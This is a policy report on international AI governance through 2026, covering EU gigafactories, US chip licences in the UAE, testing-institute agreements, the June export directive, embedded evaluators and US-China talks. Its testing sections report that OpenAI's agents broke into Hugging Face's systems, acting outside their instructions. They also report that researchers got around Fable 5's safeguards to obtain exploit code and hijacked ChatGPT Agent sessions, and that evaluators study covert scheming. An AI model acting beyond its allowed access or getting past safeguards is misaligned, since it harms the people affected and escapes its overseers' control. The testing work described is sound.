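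Routine audits under the 2021 regulation cover a machine's operating costs and how its users used their computing time. An auditor could confirm that a company received 10,000 hours for training a language model without learning whether the model helps people design weapons. The host must also protect users' trade secrets, which could make deeper inspection difficult unless the hosting agreement or access rules provide for it.

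The gigafactory tender requires compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the most complete service package includes safety filters and auditing tools. The 2026 regulation requires the hosting agreement to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the site to protect the EU's security and other strategic interests. It leaves the details to negotiators, who could use this clause to add model evaluations. The regulation gives no public body an explicit power to test a model, approve a large training run or stop one.

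The AI Act partly fills the gap because it regulates the companies that provide models. But its duties for general-purpose models mainly concern those on the EU market, so a model trained in Europe but used only elsewhere might fall outside them. Hosting the chips would then give the EU less influence over the model than it might expect.

The 2026 regulation also allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. The EU selects the projects in a competition and must make their results widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The provision does not delay publication if a model turns out to be dangerous, but the selection rules could require such a delay.

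### Bids and delays

By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen any AI gigafactories. Its 2025 survey of interest had drawn 77 projects for 60 locations, when the Commission had expected four or five. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen member states then signed the joint purchasing agreement. The consortia were slower to commit when formal bidding opened on 30 July 2026.

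Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the original November deadline for AI gigafactory bids to 3 December after receiving none. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for it, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The deadline for large sites has since moved to 30 December, and the Commission plans to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. They will then have up to 18 months to start operating.

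The gigafactories will still use American chips, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware. The tender encourages the gradual use of European chips, but until those are competitive, a change in US export policy could delay a site that met every European condition. US export policy has had a more direct role in the Gulf.

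### Microsoft, G42 and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials and members of Congress had been concerned about G42's links to Chinese technology companies, and the investment brought the company closer to an American supplier.

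Microsoft and G42 also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft described it as an agreement between the two companies, written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. By that description it is a private contract, although it gives assurances to both states. The companies summarised its subjects, which included security, export rules and responsible AI, but did not publish the text.

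Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 would have to check who its customers were and prevent Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train models. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Smith also discussed a later stage in which model weights might move to the UAE, perhaps in a separate secure area inside a data centre.

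The arrangement therefore gives Microsoft much of the work of enforcing a government's security policy. Microsoft has technical knowledge and daily contact with the site that inspectors would find hard to match. But it has invested in G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it may be reluctant to report a minor breach that could make it lose an export licence. Independent inspection would reduce this conflict of interest, but the arrangement, as publicly described, does not give outside inspectors a right of entry.

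### The Abu Dhabi campus and its licences

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a wider AI partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It included a planned campus with 5 gigawatts of power, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The US Department of Commerce said the computing capacity would be for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

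The first large project on the campus was Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt site involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. The companies aimed to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The announcements specified who would build and operate the site, but the chips still needed American export licences.

Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE under earlier licences. In September it had received permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in full. Later licences may have changed the terms, and outsiders might not know.

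American officials can check how foreign buyers use controlled equipment, normally with the host government's cooperation. If a buyer breaks the conditions, the department can suspend or revoke a licence, refuse future ones, and seek fines or prosecution. These penalties are weaker against a company that already has enough working chips and is willing to lose its suppliers than against one whose site still needs new chips and American support.

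### Access and oversight compared

A European state can read the main rules of its partnership, vote on many decisions and take a dispute about a hosting agreement to which it is a party to a common court. The UAE has no comparable published right to vote on American licence conditions. Its land, energy and large investments give it bargaining power, but the United States can change its export policy alone. Other countries also have a much harder time judging the Gulf arrangement, because its most important terms are in a private contract and in licences.

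American control may still be more effective when speed matters. A licensing office can stop the next shipment without waiting for a weighted majority, while a European governance body may first have to establish its authority over a consortium's activities. But American control also means that a partner could lose access for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

Both systems mainly control who can use the chips and where the technology can go, and neither provides full oversight of the models trained at its sites. An approved American company could train a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi without sending any chips to China, and an approved European company could train one at a gigafactory without breaking the ownership rules.

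Either system could include model testing. The United States could make testing a condition of a licence, but Washington would then largely decide which tests to run and how to use the results, unless the UAE negotiated a role. EuroHPC could require testing of every project that used public computing time, under rules its members had agreed. To cover the rest of a gigafactory, EuroHPC would also have to extend the requirement to private customers, and write it into the contracts before the consortia had built the sites and sold the capacity.

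## Agreements between AI testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

Governments test AI models through institutes that work under agreements with one another and with developers. This testing has developed separately from the shared computing sites, and no treaty governs the agreements. In 2026 the US government twice restricted foreign access to American models, which tested how much the agreements could guarantee without a treaty.

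### The institutes founded after Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain turned an existing task force into its AI Safety Institute. The United States set up an institute of the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024.

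The Bletchley promise was voluntary, and neither the British nor the American institute had a legal right to see an unreleased model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given the British institute early access. The institute could offer expertise and tools in return for access. In May 2024 it published Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations, which lets testers in different countries run the same test with the same settings.

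Both institutes later changed their names and purposes. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and dropped subjects such as bias to concentrate on crime and national security. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and the Commerce Department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI was therefore supposed to work with foreign testers while resisting rules their governments might base on the results.

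### The memoranda of 2024

On 1 April 2024 the US commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum of understanding, effective immediately, on cooperation between their countries' AI testing institutes. The institutes planned to develop common tests, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

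The memorandum let each institute use what the other had learned, though only the companies could grant access to their models. In June 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to the American institute, which did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until August.

The American institute announced that agreement alongside a similar one with OpenAI. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on evaluation, and work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not define a "major" model, set a number of testing days or specify how deep the access would be. Each company could still release a model regardless of the test results.

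| | US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | International network, from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | At least one public model for a joint test | Each company's major new models | Mostly models with published weights |
| When | No fixed time | Before and after release | After release |
| With what tools | Common tests, possible staff exchanges | Access to the model, at an unspecified depth | Shared test questions and methods |
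| Who sees the results | The two institutes | The institute and the company, with British involvement | Members, then the public |
| Power to delay a release | None | None | None |

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their report on o1 shows how much results can depend on who runs the test. The American institute gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it kept private. The model solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level challenges, compared with 46% for the best other model. Partners who made a model's release depend on a test would first have to agree on which institute's test to use.

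OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the agreements led to. The British institute worked with the company on testing safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but by combining them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, they could take over a user's session about half the time. This is a good argument for continuing access after release, because early access helped the testers but they needed more time to develop a working attack.

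In September 2025 the British and American governments included the institutes' partnership in a wider technology memorandum, which was also non-binding. The United States suspended work on the memorandum that December over trade disputes. Both governments still tested an Anthropic model before its release in June 2026, so the institutes' testing evidently did not depend on the memorandum.

### An international network for comparing methods

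Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science in Seoul in May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. Members shared research and testing methods but had no right to access one another's unreleased models.

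The network's first three joint exercises mostly studied the tests themselves.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Two models with published weights | Some with published weights, some without |
| Tasks | Academic knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages | More than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | AI agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |
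| Main lesson | Small differences in method can change the scores | Safeguards vary with the language and the type of harm | Testers need common settings before they can compare agents |

The second exercise covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes had both another AI model and speakers of each language judge the replies, and the two sometimes disagreed. For example, a reply might open with a refusal and then give part of the forbidden answer, which one reviewer could count as safe and another as harmful. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers, better checks on the AI judge, and translations that fit the local culture.

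Such disagreements would matter under an inspection treaty, because a company could challenge an unfavourable finding by pointing to an institute that had scored the same replies differently. The exercises are useful preparation for such a treaty. However, the reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant, although most of the leading developers are American.

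In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. The new purpose is narrower but probably easier for the US government to accept, because agreeing on how to measure a risk does not commit a government to limiting it.

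### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

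Three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

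National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. American export law can treat access by a foreigner in the United States as an export, so keeping a model on American servers does not avoid the controls. They can also cover indirect use, such as when a company's software automatically forwards a foreign employee's request to the model.

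The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was a minor problem because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and another part of the department had restricted the model.

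On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

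The directive's wording also covered foreign governments' testers, including the British officials who had helped to examine Fable 5 before its release. The terms that ended the dispute favoured American testers. Anthropic promised the US government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. It also promised technical staff and computing capacity for the government's tests. Anthropic said it hoped this could become a template for international coordination, but it did not promise the same to other governments.

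### The interruption of British access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

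The institute already lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided the model, which the company said was available only to certain US organisations. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld it because of the White House request or its own restrictions. De Zoete also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

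A rule that American testers go first can leave British testers very little time, even if it doesn't exclude them. If a developer allowed 20 business days for testing before release and the US review took 15, the British institute would have five. It would lose those too if the US review ran late and the developer kept to its launch date.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the September message as a request, so the companies were apparently free to refuse. But after June they knew the government could follow a request with an export control directive, and they also had contracts, licences and future releases to consider. An informal request could therefore have much the same effect as an order, without officials having to cite any legal power.

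The policy changed within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it in a speech the next day. NDTV Profit reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

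Britain had advantages that most members of the network lack, including the best-funded AI testing institute, close intelligence ties with Washington and a king whom American executives wanted to meet. Testers from Kenya or Singapore could not count on the same treatment. The reports also describe a change in American policy rather than a signed agreement, so an administration official who wants to delay British testing in future may not have to break a written commitment.

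### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While governments argued about access to models before release, the companies began to let private evaluators work inside their offices. They did so mainly because AI agents had acted outside their instructions in a series of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the break-in with a third researcher.

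The three had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Both companies then promised longer and deeper access. They also had a political reason, because they had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun work with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

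METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners banking regulators place inside large banks. This overstates METR's authority, since bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

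OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards.
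- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

The list of four firms comes from IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Their terms differ, and Apollo's are among the most fully described.

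| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools comparable to those of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, privileged legal material, details of model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
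| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, with a procedure for asking to speak to others |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
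| Public comment on the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how restrictions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but readers may learn that the company declined to confirm something without learning what it was.

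OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and several critics say the company has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

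Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi is less critical, welcoming the choice of evaluators and the voluntary step but concluding that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. Apollo's access is useful for the four questions it has agreed to study, but METR's position at Anthropic makes it easier to find problems that nobody thought to list in advance.

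Government institutes could learn from both arrangements. Evaluators inside a company can follow a model through training and internal use, whereas pre-release testers usually have only a few days to examine a nearly finished model. But the announced terms cover access and publication, and do not give the evaluators power to stop a training run or a release. Their contracts also would not prevent a US government directive like the one in June, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, from cutting off any foreign member of an embedded team.

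### How much a treaty would have helped

The June directive and the September request raise different legal problems. The directive was a formal act under export control law. The United States would very probably insist that an AI treaty include an exception for national laws and regulations, like the one in Article 19 of the space station treaty. That exception would have made the directive lawful. Britain could have demanded consultations, but Anthropic would still have had to cut off British testers.

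A treaty without the exception would have given Britain a stronger claim, but American officials might then have needed new legislation from Congress to keep the promise. The station negotiators avoided that requirement, and a government more worried about AI than about space hardware seems unlikely to accept it.

The treaty would have been more useful in September. A White House office's request is not a law or regulation, so an exception worded like Article 19 would not clearly cover it. If the United States had promised to let developers share unreleased models with Britain, asking them to stop would probably have broken that promise. Washington could have issued a formal order instead, as it had in June, but officials would then have had to name a legal power and defend using it against a close ally. They might have decided that going first was not worth the trouble.

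Even this depends on what the treaty required. The companies gave Britain access voluntarily, and a treaty would have bound only states. An American promise not to obstruct testing would have covered the September request but left Anthropic free to withhold Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons. To guarantee a test of every frontier model, the United States would have had to promise to make its companies cooperate, which goes well beyond anything in the 2024 agreements.

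A treaty might also have been slow. The American authorities ended both interruptions within about three weeks, while the station treaty sets no overall deadline for resolving a dispute. For Britain, personal diplomacy in October probably worked faster than formal consultations would have. A treaty would be more useful to countries that cannot get a meeting at the White House.

Some protection is possible at the lower levels. In June Anthropic could not sort its many users by nationality in real time, but it could have identified a dozen testers from a partner institute. An implementing arrangement could name these testers, and the Commerce Department could license them in advance to work on an isolated system under the company's control. Testing could then continue while the model was unavailable to the public. This would have been especially useful in June, because British testers could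 have given a second opinion on whether the reported flaw was serious.

A treaty could make such a licence harder to withdraw. It could require the host to give written reasons, to let testers finish work already under way unless there was an immediate danger, and to renew any suspension it wanted to keep beyond a fixed period. These terms would leave the final decision with the host, so they are more realistic than an unconditional right of access. They would still be hard for the Trump administration to accept, since the president dismissed worldwide AI regulation in September as a "globalist scheme".

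## Talks and calls for a new international body in 2026

While British testers lost and regained access to American models, the United States was discussing AI risks with China, and a group of other countries called for a new international institution. By early December 2026, none of this had produced a binding agreement.

### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the US administration changed.

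President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived talks between the US and China on AI. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue but gave no agenda, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and that he expected talks to start within four to eight weeks.

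Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

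Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If American AI agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face, entered a Chinese power company's network, Washington could explain at once that nobody had ordered it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and it would need to know whom to call. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House text does not specify which agencies will run the channel, how it will work or which incidents it covers.

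Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the promised exchange, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi speaks more generally about keeping AI under human control. Bessent did not define a "major" action or describe any way to check compliance.

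The dispute over chips continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

### Agencies that can test and agencies that can decide

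Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' consent will achieve little until both governments have agencies that can act on it. The think tank describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know how to test models have little power over them, while those with power know much less about testing.

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models but no power to block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency have more authority, but they specialize mainly in cybersecurity. The Treasury has a leading role because the dialogue grew out of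 trade talks that Bessent ran, but his staff is small and AI is outside the department's usual work.

China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, economic ministries, security services and armed forces all have a stake in AI policy, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Neither government appears to have settled on a lead agency for the dialogue.

An executive order of June 2026 started to fill the gap on the American side. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and has security agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered". The test would be hard to use in talks with China, because American negotiators could not explain what result triggers a review.

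Asia Society sees the 2024 talks as a warning. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models, and the channel ended after the change of president. The channel's end is weak evidence that such institutions are needed, since the Trump administration might have dropped a Biden-era channel whoever had run it. The unanswered questions about the incident channel are stronger evidence.

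Over one to two years, Asia Society expects a layered arrangement of technical exchanges between expert bodies, political oversight by diplomats and security officials, and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Nuclear and radiological risks may also be a practical early subject, because neither government wants third parties to gain these capabilities. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for such risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The space station's negotiators had an easier start because their agencies had already worked together for years before governments began drafting a treaty.

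### Safety work in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) describes a more modest plan, "AI safety in parallel", that would need less authority on either side. Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The two would exchange limited information on new threats and on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

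The exchange would have to be selective, because knowing how to test for a capability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Officials will rarely have such precise figures, so in doubtful cases he would limit them to discussing general approaches to testing. He thinks the United States could also learn from China, which requires companies to register and test many models and has written detailed technical standards.

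The plan does not require the Americans to trust Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, because detailed questions would often show whether the Chinese had thought about it. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action, since a government could still decide to accept the risk for military advantage.

MacCarthy and Schonander also recommend technical exchange over arms control in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*. They would keep export controls and the debate over open-weight models out of the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, and says China would not accept a passive role in a review system that the United States alone had defined. China might therefore reject a joint test scored with CAISI's methods, even if the methods were sound.

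Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact that goes further, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She agrees with Sheehan that the two countries need not trust each other, but he thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. His plan suits today's institutions because experts can compare tests without the power to stop a release. It would do little if one side discovered that the other was about to release a dangerous model.

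### The call of 21 September

Countries outside the US–China talks have no say in them but would share the consequences of a serious accident. On 21 September, at the United Nations in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for international control. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has a demand for each of three groups:

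- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make scientific expertise and trusted evaluation available in every region.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

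Twenty-two people, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed it by the launch. They included leaders from Norway, Finland (two signatories), Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and South Africa, as well as the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates and the president of the European Commission.

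The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories of the call published by the Dutch government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The countries that host most frontier developers had therefore not endorsed the demand to test those developers' models. The signatories still have some leverage through Dutch lithography machines and the American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call (LaForge and Orr, 2026, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*).

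Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is ambitious, because the call does not mention inspectors or penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. The call's first demand also depends on governments, because only they can make testing mandatory for companies.

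### What the United Nations could do

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a global AI body in 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment wrote in early 2024 that the search for a single institution had faded. Governments were too divided and the problems too varied for one body. In September 2026 Guterres returned to the idea, urging member states to explore an institution like the one proposed in the Finnish and Norwegian call.

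Guterres also welcomed a brief on the loss of human control from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and encouraged experts from frontier developers and testing institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel gives governments a common account of the risks without requiring them to agree on rules, much like the first of the four institutional models Ho and colleagues described in 2023. It could help define the capability thresholds the September call left open, but governments would still have to decide what to do when an AI model crossed one.

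A year earlier, more than 200 prominent figures had asked governments to agree on "red lines", or prohibitions, for AI by the end of 2026. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that they included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their appeal was more specific than the September call, which starts with an institution rather than the content of the rules and has no deadline. Of the commitments governments made in 2026, the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described is probably the closest to a red line.

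After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argued that the world has enough principles and needs organisations to carry them out. It proposes turning the existing testing institutes into a network that shares methods and coordinates responses without a central authority. This would build on the institutes' joint exercises but would not in itself give them access to more models.

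### A standards body founded by declaration

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the most detailed new proposal in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, dated 3 December. He sees little hope at present of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI development, and proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months.

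His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, rather than inspecting banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Its members must require extra scrutiny of transactions with blacklisted countries, and banks that fear large fines or losing access to dollars often stop doing business there altogether. The FATF has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

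An AI body could work in the same way:

1. Governments found the body through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers.
2. Its members adopt safety standards and update them quickly after incidents. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.
3. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its companies.
4. The body assesses each state's rules, certifies the states that comply and lists those that do not.
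5. Members refuse to trade AI technology with listed states.

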